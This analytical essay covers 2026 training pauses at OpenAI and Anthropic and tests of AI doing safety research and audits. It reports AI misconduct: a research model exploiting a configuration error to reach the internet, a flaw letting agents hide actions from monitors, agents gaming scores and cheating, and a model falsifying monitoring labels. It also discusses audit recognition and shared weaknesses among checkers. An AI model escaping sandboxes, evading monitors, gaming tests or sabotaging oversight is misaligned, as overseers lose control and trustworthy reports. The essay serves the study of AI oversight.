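AI developers have so far imposed their own limits. On August 18, 2026, OpenAI announced that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to deploy. Its largest planned training run was still on hold, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). Forlini reports in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) that OpenAI had never before paused development over safety.

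The attack on Hugging Face was one reason, and a new model, Astra, was the other. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards during development for any model that reaches a "Critical" level of ability, whether or not the company plans to release it. In cybersecurity, a model at this level can invent and carry out attacks on well-defended targets given only a general goal. OpenAI could not rule out that Astra had reached that level, and treated the uncertainty as a reason to act. This is the right default, because an inconclusive test would otherwise count in the model's favor.

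OpenAI restarted work one type at a time, as each moved to better isolated systems, starting with safety and alignment research. Its new monitoring uses computing power equal to about 20% of what the monitored work uses. This demand is ongoing, but it has the advantage of growing automatically with the work. OpenAI didn't quantify the effect of the pause itself. Sam Altman, its chief executive, said the company still expected to release new models soon and that the pause would affect later ones.

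Despite the August repairs, a research model used a configuration error in September to get limited access to the internet, according to Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). OpenAI contained the incident and again paused training of its most capable models. Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026) reports that this pause lasted 11 days.

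This time OpenAI tested its repairs by having teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws, which OpenAI fixed before it resumed training on October 1. That is a much better basis for restarting than it had in July, when it rebuilt a compromised service and let the evaluations continue two days later. But OpenAI ran the test and judged the result itself. In an earlier review, METR and Redwood Research had found other vulnerabilities in OpenAI's systems, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. They said they had not verified that OpenAI had fixed these vulnerabilities.

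Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, reports that OpenAI said it would resume training only when confident in its additional safeguards, and that it expected to "hit pause" again. Days later, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should need structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Such a rule would make stopping the default, as it is for a submarine with missing records. For now, OpenAI describes full safety cases, which are complete, evidence-based arguments that a risk is acceptable, as a goal to work towards.

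### Anthropic's delay and waiting period

On November 30, Anthropic announced that it had postponed pretraining its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. The company had decided that its security and alignment were not yet good enough for the next generation of models. No incident prompted the decision, and Anthropic will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied by January.

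Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* that Anthropic has also stopped general release of new frontier models until it improves the classifiers that detect misuse, which has delayed some launches. This protects the public from misuse but doesn't stop employees from using the models. Anthropic separately places a partial limit on internal use by waiting 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making future models more capable. Amodei calls this waiting period an experiment, and it may get longer.

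Anthropic is also moving more than 100 employees, including senior leaders from the teams that build its models, to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards. It had already moved dozens of technical employees to these areas, and Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that those earlier moves were indefinite. The transfers may well matter more than the six weeks, because each one adds someone to the checking and removes someone from the work that needs checking.

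In September, Amodei explained why he thought a slowdown had become worthwhile. In 2023, when thousands of people called for a pause, models were too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently on their own, so a pause would have given researchers little to study. Today's models misbehave in ways that researchers can examine and try to correct. He believes that spending an extra year or two on alignment before models reach critical abilities could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong.

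This is a good argument for limiting growth for a year or two, but Anthropic has announced a limit of six weeks. A company can do useful things in that time, such as closing known security holes, but it is unlikely to work out how to tell whether a model is honest.

Outsiders also can't easily confirm that the delay is real. In the comments on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), one reader asked whether Anthropic had simply reached a natural gap between training runs. Another replied that an employee would probably expose a sham. Anthropic has also just sold shares to the public, so a false statement could create legal trouble. Still, the company has not published the schedule it is departing from or the standard the model must meet in January.

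### How much time these limits buy

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, put the delay into its model of AI progress. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, reports that it postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though the group thinks this estimate is slightly too low. The delay is this short mainly because Anthropic's other research continues. Staff can still improve their methods and train smaller models, so the large training run starts from a better position in January.

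The group expects more from waiting periods, because they slow the process by which each model helps build the next.

| Limit | Delay until AI fully automates AI research | Delay until AI can do nearly all office work |
|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait, kept up throughout | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60- to 90-day wait | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |

Amodei wants Congress to require the longer wait. The estimate of its length assumes that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model, which is generous. If the rule didn't cover small improvements, a company could avoid the wait by calling each new version a minor update.

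These figures are medians of very wide distributions, from a model of events that have never happened. The ranking of the measures is more reliable than the number of days. The figures also show only how long dangerous abilities are postponed. If Anthropic uses December to make its next model much harder to steal, the delay will have been worthwhile even if it hardly changes when such abilities arrive.

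Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, does a simpler calculation. He assumes that six more generations of Claude remain before people lose control of AI, and that nothing improves during each wait. The 14-day rule would then delay the loss of control by 6 × 14 = 84 days. He considers both assumptions favorable to Anthropic and finds the result pitiful. By the same calculation, waits of 60 to 90 days would give a delay of 12 to 18 months.

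Häggström's larger complaint is that Amodei won't adopt the longer wait unless competitors have to do the same. Häggström thinks a company that might destroy the world should stop, regardless of what its rivals do. His conclusion follows if stopping would reduce the danger. Amodei would reply that it might not, because less careful developers would carry on.

### The competitive objection

Anthropic used this argument in February when it dropped its commitment to pause. According to the gaming site Attack of the Fanboy, Anthropic now promises a delay only if it thinks it is leading the race and the risk of catastrophe is significant. If every company adopted this rule and each believed it was not leading, none would have to delay.

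Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls a complete halt "infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. He describes six weeks as a very substantial delay, because only a few months usually separate the leading American companies, and their lead over Chinese developers is rarely more than a year.

This objection is hard to reconcile with the AI Futures Project's forecast. If the delay sets Anthropic's capabilities back by two or three days, competitors gain very little, and if it sets them back by six full weeks, it also improves safety more than the forecast implies. The objection applies most strongly to the limits that would gain the most time.

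Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day it announced the delay, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). One day's trading is poor evidence that investors did not mind the delay, particularly since Nolan reports that rumors of a breakthrough in breaking encryption had been circulating that weekend. OpenAI was in a weaker position when it paused in August. The Chinese business outlet Yicai relayed reports that investors were disappointed with OpenAI's growth, which lagged far behind Anthropic's, while its quarterly operating loss had widened to $12.3 billion.

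If all companies slow down together, none falls behind the others. Pachocki has called for tools to coordinate pacing "across labs and across countries", and OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* proposes collective action by developers, backed by government measures. Axios reported in September that Anthropic wants a lawful, verifiable mechanism.

Antitrust law is an obstacle, because competitors can break it by agreeing to limit what they produce. Amodei accepts that some forms of coordination would need government support. It is also difficult to verify that companies are keeping to an agreed limit, though outside evaluators embedded in each company could help.

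China is the hardest part of a slowdown. Presidents Trump and Xi agreed in September to share information about AI dangers, but Trump said afterwards that the United States would not be "putting on brakes". Lifland thinks making the risk very small will take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead, so a deal with China is probably necessary. He would pause AI research as soon as possible to show that the United States is serious, and would resume it only if negotiations failed, and then as slowly as the race allowed. Amodei seems to believe a shorter slowdown among democratic countries could achieve most of what is needed. They disagree mainly about how long alignment research will take, and nobody has good evidence on that.

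### Which limits survive commercial pressure

| What triggers the limit | Example | Who decides when it ends |
|---|---|---|
| A measured failure rate | Google's error budget | Nobody, unless an executive makes an exception |
| A capability threshold | OpenAI's August pause | OpenAI's leaders |
| A regulator's judgment | Wells Fargo and Boeing | The regulator |
| A fixed period | Anthropic's 14-day wait | Nobody, since it ends on a known date |
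| A chief executive's decision | Anthropic's pretraining delay | Anthropic's leaders |

Of these, only the limits set by regulators have clearly stayed in place after a company wanted them gone. Wells Fargo remained under its cap for more than seven years, through changes of chief executive and while its largest rival grew by more than half. Its managers had strong reasons to end the cap but could do so only by satisfying the Federal Reserve.

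A measured threshold is harder to argue with than an executive's opinion, but the company that set it can change it. When OpenAI announced its August pause, it was already rewriting the framework that contained the Critical threshold, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). It had some good reasons to rewrite it, since much of the document dated from 2023, when many of the risks were still theoretical. OpenAI's leaders can also overrule the Safety Advisory Group, although a board committee oversees their decisions. Error budgets have the same weakness in principle, but they probably last because a freeze usually delays new features by a few weeks, whereas an AI developer that pauses might lose its place in the market.

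A fixed wait is the easiest limit to plan around and to check, because an evaluator with access to the company's records can see whether researchers used a new model before the wait ended. But the wait ends on schedule whether or not anyone has found or fixed a problem. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, argues that developers should instead take "enough time" to meet reasonable safety standards. That is a better goal, but whoever decides how much time is enough will be under pressure to release.

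A chief executive can act within hours, and on evidence too vague to trigger a rule. Anthropic, for example, delayed a model without waiting for an incident. But a chief executive can reverse such a decision just as quickly. If a competitor releases a much better model, Anthropic's leaders will have to decide whether their security is good enough while they are losing customers.

Amodei's proposed law would combine several of these triggers. It would start with a 60-to-90-day wait, which a qualified agency could extend substantially, and would let the government block models whose safety had not kept up with their abilities. Lifland supports the power to block but expects endless disputes over its use, because nobody can yet measure these risks well. He would rather cap the computing power that companies may use for AI research. Such a cap would resemble the one on Wells Fargo, which limited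 a number anyone could look up in the bank's accounts. The Federal Reserve needed judgment only to decide when to lift that cap, and the decision took seven years even though regulators have studied banks' controls for decades.

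## Tests of handing safety work to AI

Slowing capability work gives safety teams more time for each model. AI might instead let them do more in the same time, and frmsaul (2026), in *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench*, calls using AI this way AI developers' main alignment strategy. But the same models speed up capability work, so safety teams keep pace only if AI speeds up their work at least as much.

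Capability researchers already get a lot of help from AI. By mid-August 2026, agents in OpenAI's research organization were running for 3.1 eight-hour days for every day a person worked, according to the company's *Research acceleration* (2026), though an agent's day isn't necessarily worth a person's. Kwa estimates that coding agents alone have more than doubled what a researcher at Anthropic gets done. The estimate assumes each line of code is as good and as concise as before, and some of his METR colleagues disagree with him. No developer appears to have published a similar figure for its safety teams, so the best evidence of how much AI helps them comes from tests of particular tasks.

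### Automated red-teaming against bug bounties

Red-teaming means attacking one's own safeguards to find weaknesses. Between April and September 2026, Anthropic ran bug bounties, which pay outsiders to do this, against the classifiers that stop its models from helping with biological weapons. It then gave the same job to an automated system. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* reports that across 24 pairings of eight bounty questions with three generations of classifiers, the system beat the best human submission in 23 and matched it in the other. The system took 24 to 48 hours, compared with weeks to months for the bounties.

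This result is impressive because the best submission from everyone who entered is a demanding baseline. But the 24 pairs are not independent, since an attack that works on one generation of a classifier may well work on the next, and all the questions concerned the same kind of weapon. The test didn't cover theft of a model's weights, misuse for hacking, or whether the model itself is honest. Anthropic has promised a fuller account but has not yet published what the system cost or how many people it competed against.

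The system also only finds weaknesses, so somebody still has to repair the classifiers. Anthropic next aims to automate investigations of attacks by users, with little or no human involvement, by January 1, 2027.

### Agents that do alignment research

Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, gave agents an open research problem in April 2026. People may one day have to supervise AI that is smarter than they are, so the experiment had a small, weak model supervise a stronger one. The weak model labels the training examples, with many mistakes, and the researcher has to find a training method that gets the strong model to do better than its teacher. The score is the share of the performance gap that the method recovers:

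gap recovered = (result − weak model's score) / (strong model's score with correct labels − weak model's score)

If the weak model is right 60% of the time and the strong one would reach 80% with correct labels, a method that gets the strong model to 70% has recovered half the gap.

Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods and recovered 0.23. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 recovered 0.97 in five days, for about $18,000. The agents worked 800 hours in total, far more than two people can work in a week, and they could invent methods while the researchers were tuning existing ones. They could also submit answers for scoring as often as they liked, so some of their success may come from fitting the test.

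The best method also worked on mathematics and programming problems, while another worked on mathematics but failed on programming. In the only attempt to use this work on a real product, Wen and colleagues tried a third method, which had recovered 0.78, on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production systems. It gained half a point, which is within the noise. They suspect that they set it up badly, and they tried only one way of getting the model's judgments.

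A larger experiment followed in August. Chen, Wen and Kirchner, in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, chose ten known faults, including deception, flattery and giving in to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's refusals). For each fault, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked for up to 48 hours on a small open model. They proposed and tested training methods and read each other's results. A method scored well only if it improved results on all of several benchmarks, and the agents never saw the benchmark questions.

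For comparison, 28 safety researchers with an average of 2.5 years' experience each had up to eight hours to propose a method. They covered seven of the ten faults. The agents beat the best human method on all seven, taking 6.4 hours on average. An agent costs about $4 an hour in model fees, compared with $150 for a researcher. Running five agents for the full 48 hours would cost $960, plus the computing power for training, while one researcher's eight hours cost $1,200.

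The comparison favored the agents, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. The humans each submitted an idea without seeing its score, whereas the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 scored attempts. On three of the seven faults, no human idea scored above zero while also passing a check that the model had kept its general abilities. People who could test and revise their ideas would surely have done better, though it is hard to say by how much. The current version of the paper has a more modest title, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, and its summary now describes the human methods as "one-shot".

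The repairs also lowered the models' scores for following instructions in all ten cases, and by 9.5 to 12 percentage points in five of them. The check missed these drops because it had too few test questions to reliably detect any smaller than about 11 to 13 points. A company might well refuse to ship a model that had lost ten points.

In the most relevant trial, Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours creating training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly stronger model, and tested more than 50 solutions. The best used only about 2,400 examples and reached an alignment score of 65%, compared with 72% for the version of Opus 4.8 that Anthropic released. That is much better than the April attempt, but the early version had already had some alignment training, so Sonnet 5's data doesn't account for the whole 65%. The score also came from the same kind of audit that Sonnet 5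 had been trying to improve results on, and nobody has tested whether the gains last through extensive further reinforcement learning.

### AI that audits other models

Researchers test AI auditors by planting faults in models and seeing whether the auditors can find them without being told what to look for. In *AuditBench*, Conmy, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained 56 models to each have one of 14 hidden behaviors, such as a secret loyalty to a country, and not to admit it when asked. An AI investigator then questioned each model using different sets of tools. The most helpful tools used other models to generate varied prompts.

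The investigator's success depended heavily on how the model had been trained to have the behavior. The behavior was easier to find when the model had learned it from invented documents than from examples of it, and harder to find when the model had been trained more thoroughly not to confess. This makes it hard to estimate how often an AI auditor will catch real faults, because nobody knows which of the planted behaviors they will resemble. The test also compared tools with one another, so it doesn't show whether human auditors would have done better.

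According to Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog*, the company's pre-release audits can catch a model trained to sabotage the company overtly. A model that sabotages quietly is harder to catch.

Models also sometimes recognize audits of this kind. If a model behaves well only when it suspects it is being tested, an agent that trains it for higher test scores could end up training it to spot tests. In the Opus 4.8 trial, Chen and colleagues rejected any method that made the model more aware of being evaluated. Anthropic has also worked to make its audits look more like real use. Both measures help only to the extent that researchers can tell when a model has recognized a test, and the model may not mention it.

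### AI reviewers of agents' records

METR and Redwood Research used AI for a messier task, investigating the attack on Hugging Face. *Humans can’t fight AI with AI* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that the transcripts alone were about as long as 10,000 novels, so the investigators used $400,000 worth of AI, which OpenAI paid for. That comes to about $300 per transcript, though some of the money went on the agents' messages and files.

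The AI analysts sometimes sided with the agents they were investigating. One did not clearly identify an agent's use of stolen credentials as malicious. A second analyst suggested that the first had been too harsh, partly because the agent had "approval from the board", meaning the agents' own message board. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the investigators, semi-jokingly called the effort a "slop-vestigation".

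*'We can't trust them completely'* (Gioino, 2026) quotes Alan Chan, a research fellow at GovAI, calling the tools "super, super unreliable". Chan wasn't one of the investigators, but his description fits what Wijk and colleagues had reported about errors in the analysis.

The choice of analyst may be to blame, since GPT-5.6 Sol had taken part in the attack. It is also possible that any model that reads millions of words of an agent justifying its actions might start to accept the justifications, as people do. The investigation doesn't distinguish between these explanations. A developer could test them by giving the same transcripts to several models and to people, with the worst incidents already marked.

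### Checkers that share weaknesses with what they check

Chen and colleagues also had Claude Opus 4.8, the same model that ran the agents, check the agents' code for rule-breaking. A later search of the records found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. Most of these agents had rerun the same method hoping for a luckier score, and none of the cheating produced a winning method. But Opus 4.8 also confirmed which suspected cases were genuine, so if it fails to recognize some kind of cheating, the true figure is higher. In the April experiment, the agents found ways of gaming the score that none of the researchers had predicted.

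Adding more AI checkers helps less than it seems if they share the same weaknesses. Suppose three checkers each miss 10% of dangerous models. If their mistakes are independent, all three will miss only 0.1% of those models. But if half of each checker's misses come from a weakness all three share, they will all miss about 5%, which is 50 times as many, even though each checker still misses 10% when tested alone.

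*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the UK's AI Security Institute, argues that a body of automated research could convince everyone that a dangerous model is safe even if no AI is trying to deceive anyone. Agents that share weights and training data will tend to make the same mistakes. Training on human approval removes the errors that people notice and leaves the ones they don't. AI also makes mistakes that a human reviewer wouldn't think to look for. The paper gives the example of an agent that gives a test file a name that reveals the test's purpose to the model.

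This argument is about what could happen, and no measured error rate supports it. Human researchers also share training and intellectual fashions. The argument is most persuasive where a mistake would stay hidden until someone had deployed the model.

Models can also do safety work badly on purpose, or at least appear to. In July 2026 Anthropic published case studies of frontier models misbehaving, including one in which a model falsified labels for AI monitoring. The case shows that this is possible, but not how common it is.

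Developers under pressure may hand over this kind of work anyway. Anthropic disclosed in its system card for Claude Opus 4.6 that staff short of time had used the model to debug the software that was evaluating it. The company noted that a misaligned model could influence its own test results this way. Having a different model do the debugging would reduce that risk, but the two models could still share blind spots.

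### Checkable answers and judgments

Bowkis and colleagues call a task "crisp" if experts can agree on whether the answer is right, and "fuzzy" if they can't. This distinction explains most of the results so far.

| Safety task | What shows whether the answer is right | Measured gain from AI in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Getting past a classifier | The attack works or it doesn't | Large |
| Reducing a known fault | Several benchmarks and an audit | Large on small models, promising on one large one |
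| Finding a planted behavior | The researchers know what they planted | Varies with how they planted it |
| Explaining what agents did and why | Investigators' reading of the records | Faster reading, with serious errors |
| Choosing what to test for | Nothing, until a missed fault turns up | None published |
| Deciding whether the remaining risk is acceptable | Nothing, possibly ever | None published |

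The boundary between checkable and uncheckable tasks can move. Reducing deception became checkable only because people had built benchmarks for it. Chen and colleagues found that improving the score on a single benchmark didn't produce a general improvement, so people have to build several good benchmarks for each fault. Wen and colleagues think designing such evaluations is now the main bottleneck in alignment research. *Three types of automated alignment work* (Cotton-Barratt, 2026) groups this design work with conceptual research, which is hard to automate because there is no reliable signal of progress.

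Capability work probably has more checkable tasks than safety work, since it is easier to measure whether a model has become better at programming than whether it has become more honest. For this reason, the essay *Will we get automated alignment research before an AI Takeoff?* forecasts that most areas of capability research will speed up tenfold before most areas of safety research do, though this is one person's estimate from a very uncertain model. Chen and colleagues expect something similar, because the most important faults may only appear after an agent has worked for days, and an experiment that takes days can't be repeated hundreds of times a week.

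Some evidence points the other way. *I underestimated safety research speedups from safe AI* describes the previous six months as a step change in how useful agents were, and predicts that other safety researchers will gain even more than its author, because their work is less conceptual. Capability research also has fuzzy parts. In July, *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) reported preliminary evidence from two case studies that agents could not yet do open-ended AI research on their own. If choosing the right question is the hard part of both kinds of work, the gap between them may be smaller than the forecast implies.

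### Meta's automated risk reviews

Meta planned to automate the decisions as well as the tests. In May 2025 NPR reported, citing internal documents, that AI would soon handle up to 90% of the company's risk assessments for product changes, including assessments of privacy and harm to children. A product team would fill in a questionnaire and usually get an instant decision, with a list of requirements to meet before launch.

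Meta replied that it was automating only low-risk decisions and that people would still handle new and complicated ones. Both statements could be true, since most changes to an app are minor. But NPR also reported that Meta was considering automation in sensitive areas, including AI safety and risks to young people. In October 2025 Meta cut jobs in its risk organization, and Business Insider reported that staff were told automation had reduced the need for those jobs.

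The questionnaire is the weak point, because a team that hasn't noticed a risk won't mention it, and a team in a hurry has a reason to describe its change as routine. Human reviewers also depend on the team's description, but they can ask follow-up questions when something sounds odd. Meta could measure the difference between AI and human review by having people review a random sample of the automatic approvals without telling them what the AI had decided.

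### Why people may remain the slowest step

At OpenAI, people still set research priorities, judge results, and decide whether to scale up, pause or deploy a model. High-level planning makes up a minimal share of what its agents write. Even on well-defined tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, people had to step in at least once in more than half of the agents' successes. OpenAI expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to become the bottleneck, and says it can't assume that safety will keep pace.

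The effect is easy to calculate. If people must do a share *h* of the work themselves and AI does the rest *s* times as fast, then:

overall speed-up = 1 / (h + (1 − h) / s)

Suppose AI works ten times as fast as people. If 5% of capability work still needs a person, capability work overall goes about 6.9 times as fast. If 20% of safety work still needs a person, safety work goes only about 3.6 times as fast, and it could never go more than five times as fast, however fast the AI became. The safety team would therefore fall further behind every month, even with the same tools. These percentages are invented, and nobody has published real ones.

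The human share of the work can also grow, because agents produce more for people to judge. At 15 minutes each, reading the descriptions of all 1,601 methods in the August experiment would take one person ten working weeks. Nobody needs to read them all when the best can be found by score. But an investigator's report or a safety argument has no such score, and a busy reader may approve it because it looks thorough, much as some of Anthropic's reviewers dismissed genuine warnings.

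A developer can make some decisions in advance by agreeing that a particular test result will stop the work, but it can't do this for a fault nobody has thought of yet. Someone then has to decide how much of the unfamiliar evidence to believe and, if AI has summarized it, how far to trust the summary.
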